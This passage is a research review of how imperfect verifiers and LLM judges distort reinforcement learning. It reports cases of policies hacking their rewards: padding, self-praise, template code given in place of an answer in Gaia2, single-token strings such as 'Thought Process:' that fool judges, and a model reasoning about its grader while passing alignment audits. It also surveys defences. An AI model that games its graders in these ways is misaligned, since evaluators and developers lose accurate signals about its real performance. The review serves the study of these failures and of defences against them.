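In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted one particular wrong answer to each. They kept the number of verifier errors the same but varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

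The reason sharing matters is that all the problems update the same weights. Suppose the policy is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer on every problem. The verifier accepts that answer on a share *u* of the problems, and accepts a share *V* of all the policy's outputs. Before any division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer gets an advantage of 1 − *V* where the verifier accepts it and −*V* where it doesn't. The average is

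*u*(1 − *V*) − (1 − *u*)*V* = *u* − *V*

If the verifier accepts the answer on half of the problems, training makes the answer more likely when the pass rate is 30% and less likely once it reaches 60%. The full analysis weights each problem by how likely the agent is to give the answer on it and by how strongly updates on that problem affect others. Even the full analysis covers only part of the effect and doesn't predict where training ends.

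Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the share fell to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different mistake for each problem, but averaged 16% when it accepted the same mistake for all 64. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. The 16% average is unreliable because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and half of them ended below the starting share. With a learning rate three times as high, the share of wrong answers rose by an average of 60 percentage points when all the problems shared one mistake. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, sharing the mistake made almost no difference.

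For a search agent, a wrong reference answer resembles Zhang's faulty tests. If the reference answer lists only Koh Phi Phi as the filming location of *The Beach*, the error wastes some training but doesn't teach the agent a method it can use on other questions. A judge that accepts any claim followed by "according to official records" would be much more dangerous, because the agent could use that phrase on every question.

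### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye argued in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026) that training tolerates a good deal of error. Zhu and Kang reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Gupta and Joshi compared these and related studies and found that they mostly tested different kinds of error.

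The studies that found high tolerance to errors flipped rewards at random. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of training without errors, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips.

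Zhu and Kang instead replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Scores fell by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when they all were. When a question has one of these wrong references, the verifier rejects every correct answer and consistently rewards a mistake the model is already prone to make. Random flips spread the reward over many wrong answers, so none of them is reinforced much.

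The different kinds of error explain much of the dispute, but not all of it. A loss of 9.8 points when every reference answer is supposedly wrong is smaller than "destructive" suggests, and 16.4% of those answers were actually correct. Random errors can also do harm. In Lv and colleagues' study, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a drift penalty and without the usual limit on the size of updates, and restoring that limit recovered about 6 points.

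Results with real model verifiers also call for caution. When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model as the verifier, training stalled at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter verifier. *VerifyBench*, another study in the survey, found that judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. If half of the test answers were correct, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62. Random errors at that level should only slow learning, so the judges' errors were probably not random.

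### Wrong scores and wrong rankings

A verifier can give every output the wrong score and still train the policy well, because training depends mainly on whether the better output gets the higher score. For example, if the true scores of two rollouts are 0.9 and 0.6 and the verifier gives them 0.6 and 0.3, GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from the true scores.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of about 4 billion parameters that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A program could compute exactly which features decided the outcome, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation. They then trained the same model with seven kinds of faulty verifier.

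They measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The true score before training was 0.73. Where the table gives two scores, each is from a separate run.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Works from rules with one missing | about 0.02–0.04 | 0.88, 0.84 |
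| Can't tell certain related features apart | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Gives no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision itself | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The verifiers that mostly preserved the correct ranking did little or no harm. One of these, which was missing a rule, scored the trained model's explanations at 0.62 in one run when their true score was 0.88. However, one run with the verifier that confused related features lost slightly more than the researchers had predicted, and the language-model judge was tested in only one run.

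With two of the harmful verifiers, the policy learned to pad its explanations. An explanation that cites nearly every feature always determines the decision, so the policy cited up to 8.6 features on average when only about three mattered. The padding resembles the irrelevant facts that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found in answers trained for factuality. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because nearly every rollout got the decision right, which left 137 of the 150 updates with no learning signal.

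Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers that score too generously do more damage than those that score too harshly, and advise developers to prefer harsh ones. The final scores support this less clearly than the paper's title suggests. Random misreading at 15% made the verifier too harsh, yet it did almost as much damage as the most exploited generous verifier. The claim holds only after adjusting for selection error and for the number of updates that had any effect. With those adjustments, generous verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage, but this estimate comes from only 13 runs.

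When the researchers repeated the experiment in different software, the padding reappeared, but the damage from the most exploited verifier fell from about 0.22 to between 0.02 and 0.10. They tested several explanations for the difference and confirmed none. Selection error is therefore a useful warning before training, but it can't yet predict how large the damage will be.

### Why rising reward doesn't expose the problem

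In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study how training reward can rise while accuracy falls. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of outputs it accepts and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The training reward is *p*, but accuracy is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the training reward rises by 0.3 and accuracy falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

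Whether *q* grows depends on two effects. First, accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so a larger *q* tends to produce more of them. Second, learning to give correct answers can itself make accepted errors more or less likely. In one harmful case, an update that favours detailed answers over empty ones may favour padded answers even more.

The paper also proves that the verifier's feedback can't reveal these errors. The proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted output is correct and one where some are wrong. The policy, its rollouts and its rewards are identical in both, so no program given only this record can tell the two worlds apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs.

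The proof allows for every possible set of accepted errors, but developers usually know some errors to look for. For example, they know that an empty answer is wrong and that a biography of Britney Spears shouldn't be mostly about Mississippi. This knowledge comes from outside the verifier, and Moya and colleagues prove only that the verifier's feedback isn't enough by itself.

### What changes when the policy is a search agent

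None of these experiments trained an agent that searches the web, and Gupta and Joshi found no training study of agent verification published by September 2026. The calculations of J and of the advantages still apply to agents trained with GRPO, but the measured losses may not.

In the earlier example, the agent answers 6% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts every correct answer and, initially, 1% of wrong ones. The effect on learning depends on the kind of error. If the judge's errors are random, the advantage gap falls from 4.21 to 3.90, so learning slows by about 7%. If the errors are tied to particular answers, about 13.5% of the rewarded answers are wrong, and training may preserve that share while making rewarded answers more common. If all the errors come from one phrase that works on every question, the agent could learn to use it everywhere.

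Hard questions make it more likely that a false positive is the only rewarded answer in its group. With a success rate of 6% and independent rollouts, a group of eight contains no correct answer 61% of the time. If the verifier wrongly accepts one answer in such a group, that answer gets all the positive advantage. Filtering out the hardest questions, as Wan and colleagues did, should reduce this risk.

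A verifier's error rates can also change as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems. If the 17% and 49% rates applied to the same set of answers, the verifier would accept 51% of correct answers and 83% of wrong ones. J would then be −0.32, and further training would make the policy worse.

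## What policies have learned to exploit in their judges

Egashira and colleagues deliberately put trigger words such as "python" into their verifiers. Policies have also found weaknesses that nobody planted. The case closest to web search comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, 2026), a set of tasks in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, contacts and a calendar. In the search tasks, the agent reads through the apps to answer a question, such as which city most of the user's friends live in. It doesn't use the web, but like a web agent it has to gather facts from several places and report an answer.

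### Code in place of an answer

The Gaia2 verifier checks only the agent's actions that change something, such as sending a message, and ignores what the agent reads. It compares these actions with those in a human-written solution. A program compares details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and a judge compares free text. In a search task, the only action checked is the final message to the user, so the whole reward depends on it.

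During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code. In the published example, the agent has to find the contact who shares the most calendar events with the user. It writes a message that is supposed to give the most common contact, but puts a long string of template code with nested conditions in place of the name. The judge accepted the message even though it named nobody.

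This judge had the correct answer to compare with the message. A reference answer protects against many errors, but only if the judge makes the comparison. Froger and colleagues say that the code overwhelmed the judge. The judge may instead have treated a program for finding the contact as equivalent to naming the contact, and the example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The researchers then added the same message-style check to every task. They report that it stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. But their account, a short passage in an appendix, omits the number of training runs, the share of rollouts that contained code, and the success rates before and after the fix. It shows that a policy can find such an exploit in a search task, but not how often this happens or how much it affects success rates.

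Froger and colleagues measured the verifier's accuracy on 450 hand-labelled rollouts. When it accepted a rollout, it was right 99% of the time, compared with 53% for a single judge that received all the actions and criteria at once. But these rollouts came from running various existing models on the tasks, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how accurate the verifier would be on a policy that has trained against it. They also tested the verifier by altering correct solutions in known ways, and they acknowledge that such tests catch only the failures someone has anticipated.

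### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

A judge with a rubric makes many small decisions about each answer, and any of them can give undeserved credit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent progress came from such credit. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions without tools. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

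A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but had no influence on the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers collected the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't at the previous check, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training, as a share of all criteria | New credits that the whole panel rejected during training |
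|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge in medicine, the whole panel rejected about two in three of the new credits. The rejection rate for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored their answers higher overall.

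These percentages describe only new credits, not the whole reward, and they can rise without any increase in exploitation. Suppose real improvement earns 60 new credits between two checks and the judge's mistakes add 40, so the share of bad credits is 40%. If real improvement later slows to 20 new credits while the mistakes still add 40, the share rises to 67%. This may explain some of the rise in medicine, where the policy's real progress did slow.

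But it can't be the whole explanation, because the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had stopped. In medicine, the panel's score under the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Scores on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, show the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell back to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge therefore still helped, and the policy kept most of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues write that it lost a quarter of the HealthBench gain, though their figures give about a fifth.

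The panel can also be wrong. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. The experts might therefore have sided with this judge in some cases where the panel rejected its credit, and some of the 15% to 28% may not be errors. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The two judges were four to six points apart on an ordinary accuracy test, so a developer choosing the cheaper one would have had little reason to expect the large difference in training.

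### Three ways of being too generous

The four runs produced 53,447 new credits that the whole panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described what had gone wrong, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds of failure. The last column of the table illustrates them with invented answers, using one criterion from the rubrics. That criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

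| Failure | Share | Case from the study | Answer that would wrongly get credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Several examples, where the criterion required at least three, each with an explanation | "Plasma volume grows more than red cell mass" |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | A recommendation without the required reason for it | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy" |
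| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Text on the right topic that doesn't make the specific claim | "Pregnancy changes the blood" |

The judge's instructions require it to reject a criterion if any part is unmet, with an exception for lists of examples. Yet the most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting one required part and overlooking another. Repeating the instruction more firmly may not help much. A citation judge for a search agent would make the same mistake if it gave full credit to a sentence when the source supports only half of it.

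The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the failures come from rubric checking in general rather than from one model's particular weaknesses. This is plausible, but one model wrote all the descriptions and another sorted them, so the similarity could partly reflect how those two models describe and sort mistakes.

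### When the rubric omits what matters

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still give the worse answer a higher score. For example, a rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each require a particular fact and one that requires the answer to contain no false statements. Even a judge that made no errors would give 6 out of 10 to an answer with five of the facts and no false statements, and 7 to an answer with seven of the facts and four false statements.

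The rubrics in this study were about as lopsided, with 90.2% of the weight on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, and 8.6% on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. In medicine, training with the strong judge raised the share of reward criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which are easy to add to any medical answer. The share of these criteria that the policy met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

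The panel then compared this trained policy with the original model on 500 medical questions. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a 1-to-7 scale.

| Quality | Original model | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
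| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. But even in the best of the four runs, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting point.

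The instructions for the comparison without the rubric favoured the original model, whose answers were much shorter. They told the judges to lower the score for factual correctness according to the number of false claims, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. When the trained policy met more of the criteria that reward content, it made more false claims, but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed. So it may have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. For a patient, three errors in a long answer are probably still worse than one in a short answer. But the judges were models, not people, and the drop of a full point depends on how much weight they gave to brevity.

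Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The smaller drop shows that the harm varies with the questions. HealthBench rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content, but the policy had trained on the original rubrics in both cases, so the comparison doesn't test whether balanced rubrics would prevent the harm.

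### Longer answers

A judge has a *length bias* if it prefers the longer of two equally good answers. Answers getting longer during training doesn't prove this bias, because a longer answer can also genuinely meet more criteria. With the strong judge in medicine, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among the policy's answers to the same question, length had a correlation of 0.53 with meeting the criteria that reward content, and about zero with the criteria that penalise errors. The rubric alone therefore favours longer answers, much as FactGRPO's reward did.

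Both judges used the same rubrics, so comparing them suggests how much a lenient judge adds to answer length. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. In science, they became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. A judge that accepts loose matches probably rewards extra text more, because each added sentence is another chance to touch on the topic of some criterion. Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, so the exact ratios could vary, but answers grew more with the weak judge in both subjects.

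### How soon policies find a planted preference

Real judges have many preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting one preference at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on following detailed instructions and on answering health questions. One judge scored each answer with a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained a particular feature. That feature was either certain words, polite or blessing phrases, a fixed three-part format, or praise of the answer itself.

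A bonus of this size can outweigh quality. Suppose four of eight answers have a rubric score of 0.8 and the other four have 0.4, and one of the poor answers ends by praising itself, which raises its reward to 0.9. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +1.15, compared with +0.67 for each good answer and −1.28 for each of the other poor ones. The update therefore reinforces the self-praising answer more strongly than any one of the good answers.

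Wang and colleagues dated the start of the exploitation to the step where the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers and the total reward had clearly diverged from the rubric score. They repeated the calculation with 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

| Planted preference | Task | Step when exploitation began | Range over the 12 thresholds | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
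|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite phrases | Health | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Certain words | Health | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Polite phrases | Instructions | never | – | – | – |
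| Three-part format | Health | never | – | – | – |

The policy exploited six of the eight combinations. Whether it exploited a preference depended on the task as well as the judge. Polite phrases took over by step 68 in health answers, where a reassuring closing line is natural, but did not take over in the instruction tasks during the run. The researchers suspect that in the two unexploited cases the policy produced the feature too rarely to find the exploit, and that it might have found it with more training.

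The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. A ratio of 0.53 means that the odds of finding self-praise in a successful answer were about half those in an unsuccessful one. Features with a low ratio took longer to spread, probably because training towards good answers at first made these features rarer. This fits Egashira and colleagues' results with trigger phrases. The evidence is thin, because there are only six points and the order isn't perfect, with the highest ratio, 1.09, belonging to the third-fastest case.

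Self-praise was the last planted preference that policies learned to exploit, and it did the most harm. Training without a planted preference raised scores from 31.7 to 33.3 on a benchmark for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. All six exploiting policies scored below these policies. The two that learned to praise themselves did worst, with scores of 23.7 and 36.1, well below the model before training. This exploit took more than 450 steps to appear, so a shorter training run would have missed it.

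Another judge may not detect the damage either. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the self-praising policy from the instruction tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the planted preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may share that preference.

### Collapse into a formula

In five of the six cases, the share of answers with the preferred feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after the policy found the planted preference. Answers to unrelated questions began to include the same closing line or favoured words. In the instruction tasks, programs that examined the training logs reported answers filled with variations of "empower".

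The three-part format spread more slowly. When simply asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B managed the format in 66% of attempts and the other features in 95% to 100%. So the policy had found the format but couldn't reliably produce it. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made little difference, and the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers in every case. A larger model might produce the format more easily and exploit it sooner, but these experiments all used a 4-billion-parameter policy.

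These policies still attempted the task and attached the formula to their answers. In a more severe collapse, the formula replaces the answer, as it did for Gaia2's agent and the models trained with the "python" trigger. Those policies could earn full reward without solving anything, so training put no pressure on them to keep the ability to solve the task.

The collapse into near-total refusal in some KnowRL runs looks similar, but the judge classified those refusals correctly, and the reward favoured them by design. A developer who sees such a collapse needs to find out whether the judge is accepting outputs it should reject or the reward is working as written, because a better judge would help only in the first case.

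### Are fabricated citations an exploit?

An invented reference looks the same as a real one to a judge that doesn't look it up. If such a judge rewards answers that seem well sourced, a policy without a search tool could earn more reward by making up sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models behave as this explanation of fake citations predicts. Naboulsi preregistered the predictions and analysis before any model answered a question.

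Naboulsi compared 12 versions of openly available models from three families. Each family included a base model, trained only to continue text, and versions from three successive later stages of training. The first was trained to imitate example answers, and the second to learn from preferences between answers. The third was the final release, which in two of the families came from reinforcement learning. Each version answered, from memory, 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions called for well-known sources, some for real but obscure ones, and some for sources that don't exist.

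On the questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final versions. Most of the increase came from the first stage, training on example answers, which raised the odds of fabrication to 10 times those of the base models. The odds reached 17 times the base level after the second stage and showed no visible increase after the last, which used reinforcement learning. This fits poorly with the idea that models learn to fabricate because it earns reward, since imitating examples involves no reward.

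The base models were also not especially honest. An answer without citations counted as free of fabrication, and only 5% to 21% of their answers contained any citation, compared with 76% to 84% for the final versions. Much of the increase in fabrication therefore came from the models citing more often.

The results did not support the registered prediction that fabrication would rise fastest for obscure sources, where an honest answer is possible but a model is unlikely to remember the source. The estimated effect was small, and its confidence interval included zero. When Naboulsi added three more models, the estimate turned slightly negative.

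Changing only the request gave the clearest result. The later-stage models fabricated in 34.2% of answers with a neutral prompt and in 73.7% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. For the base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, although a fourth base model, added afterwards, fabricated more often when asked for citations. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect.

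Reward hacking would explain this, but so would instruction-following. A model that has learned to follow instructions has to invent sources if someone insists on two, it remembers none, and it can't look anything up. Naboulsi acknowledges this and answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training and measures whether fabrication changes too.

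The study also trained a simple statistical model on surface features of citations, such as how many there were, without checking whether the sources existed. This judge ranked the final version of a model above its base version in 85.8% of pairs, mostly because of the number of citations. The result shows that a judge that merely counts sources could reward fabrication, but not that any real judge behaves this way.

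A search agent can retrieve real sources instead of inventing them, and a program can check whether a cited passage exists, as DR Tulu's reward does. Retrieval doesn't eliminate fabrication, though. Naboulsi cites an earlier study in which commercial legal research tools fabricated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search a database of cases before answering.

### Reasoning about the grader

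Most of these studies infer an exploit from the policy's answers. Qi and colleagues (2026), whose work Naboulsi summarises, also examined the policy's reasoning. They trained a frontier-scale model by reinforcement learning in 80 environments, chosen because their grading was easy to exploit. They then searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how it was being graded and how to get a high score. One such pattern, which they call grader sycophancy, appeared in 27% of episodes.

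The environments were hand-picked, so this figure doesn't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary training. More worryingly, the trained model misbehaved well outside the environments where it had learned to exploit the grading. Yet on the standard automated audit and many of the usual alignment tests, it scored about as well aligned overall as the model it started from.

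## Making the reward harder to exploit

Developers can change the judge, the rubric or the way training uses the score. They can also monitor a run and stop it if they see signs of exploitation. Gupta and Joshi sort the published remedies into ten families and find that researchers tested most of them against only one kind of error. Only seven studies tried a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

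### Stronger judges

Replacing the judge with a better one is the most common remedy, and it clearly reduced exploitation in the Scale AI experiments on medicine and science. But a more accurate verifier doesn't always train a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a model trained to check answers, is far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. Policies trained with Math-Verify learned to write their answers in the form this strict checker accepts, which is one likely reason the gain was small. TinyV sends only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small model, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

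A judge model's size is a poor predictor of its accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with their panel on medical criteria. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of the criteria, close to the 120-billion-parameter version's 92.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, because it wrongly credited 37.1% of all the criteria.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2026) tested judge models by replacing answers with single symbols, such as a colon, or with stock openings like "Thought Process:". According to the survey's summary, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. When a policy was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Simple patterns fooled verifiers that write an explanation first in up to 77.9% of cases, but verifiers that classify an answer directly resisted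 them.

Using a judge that reasons before scoring may hide exploitation without preventing it. In another study in the survey, policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

Judges' errors are correlated, so adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In Kohli's study, the best way of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual judges and independent ones. In another study, a different method made two of the trick phrases ineffective, but neither study trained a policy with the combined verdicts.

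### Retraining the judge on its mistakes

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested a more targeted fix. With an ordinary yes-or-no judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The researchers searched the judge's likely outputs for short strings that would flip its verdict, then retrained it to reject answers containing them.

Gupta and Joshi report that this cut the mean number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the fall in the mean.

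When the researchers searched again, they found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The risk during training is lower than these rates suggest, because the search works directly on the judge, while a policy has to come across a string in its own rollouts. But the result shows that retraining removes known mistakes and leaves the judge prone to similar ones. A developer of search agents could retrain a judge on known exploits in the same way, for example on messages like the one in Gaia2 that contained code instead of a name.

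### Checking the judge's reasons

A judge can give the right score for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, address this in mathematical proofs, where there is often no final answer to compare. Their verifier lists the flaws in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal one. They first trained the verifier on experts' scores, with the reward

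score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5 because one step lacks a justification. A verifier rewarded only for its score earns full reward by giving 0.5, even if it flags a different step that is sound. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks whether the listed flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the score reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a verifier that gives the correct score but invents a flaw can earn nothing.

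The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier measured this improvement, so some of it could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no better. Since the policy's reward for a proof is the verifier's score alone, more truthful reasons for that score didn't directly make the reward more accurate.

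The reasons become useful when the verifier needs new training data. As the policy improves, its proofs contain subtler errors, and experts need more time to label them. Shao, Luo and colleagues have the verifier analyse each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported flaw passes, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

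This is one of the few remedies that update the verifier as the policy changes. It takes a lot of work to set up, because experts must grade both the proofs and the verifier's analyses of them. A citation judge could work similarly by quoting the sentence that supports a claim. A program could then confirm that the sentence is on the page, and a second model could check whether it supports the claim. The second model's check would be weaker if the two models tend to misread the same sentences.

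### Dropping part of the rubric at random

Even an accurate judge rewards the wrong behaviour if the rubric does. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that a fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. If "well organised" appears in most rubrics, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary earns that credit at every step. They therefore remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns credit every time.

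The method has to drop the same criteria for every rollout in a GRPO group, because otherwise the algorithm would compare scores based on different criteria. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method adds almost no overhead.

On average, dropping a fraction *f* of the criteria only multiplies each rollout's lead over its group by 1 − *f*, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels this. What changes is the noise. If each criterion is dropped independently, the variance of that lead is

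*f*(1 − *f*) × sum over criteria of (weight × lead on that criterion)²

Squaring makes the noise largest for a rollout that leads because of one heavily weighted criterion, and smaller for one that is slightly better on many criteria. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow the learning of single-criterion shortcuts the most. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation.

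They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's scores, where "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | No dropout, best | No dropout, late | 30% dropout, late | 50% dropout, late |
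|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. In every row, stopping the run without dropout at its best checkpoint would have given a higher score than training past the peak with dropout. But finding that checkpoint requires the stronger judge, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't afford one.

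Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The researchers ran nearly every setting only once, but they ran 50% dropout twice with the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, slightly below the score without dropout. The gains in science are larger and more consistent.

The *Block Dropout* variant drops similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes them 50% of the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8 comes from the setting where each method was run twice, and the other ordinary dropout run there beat both Block Dropout runs.

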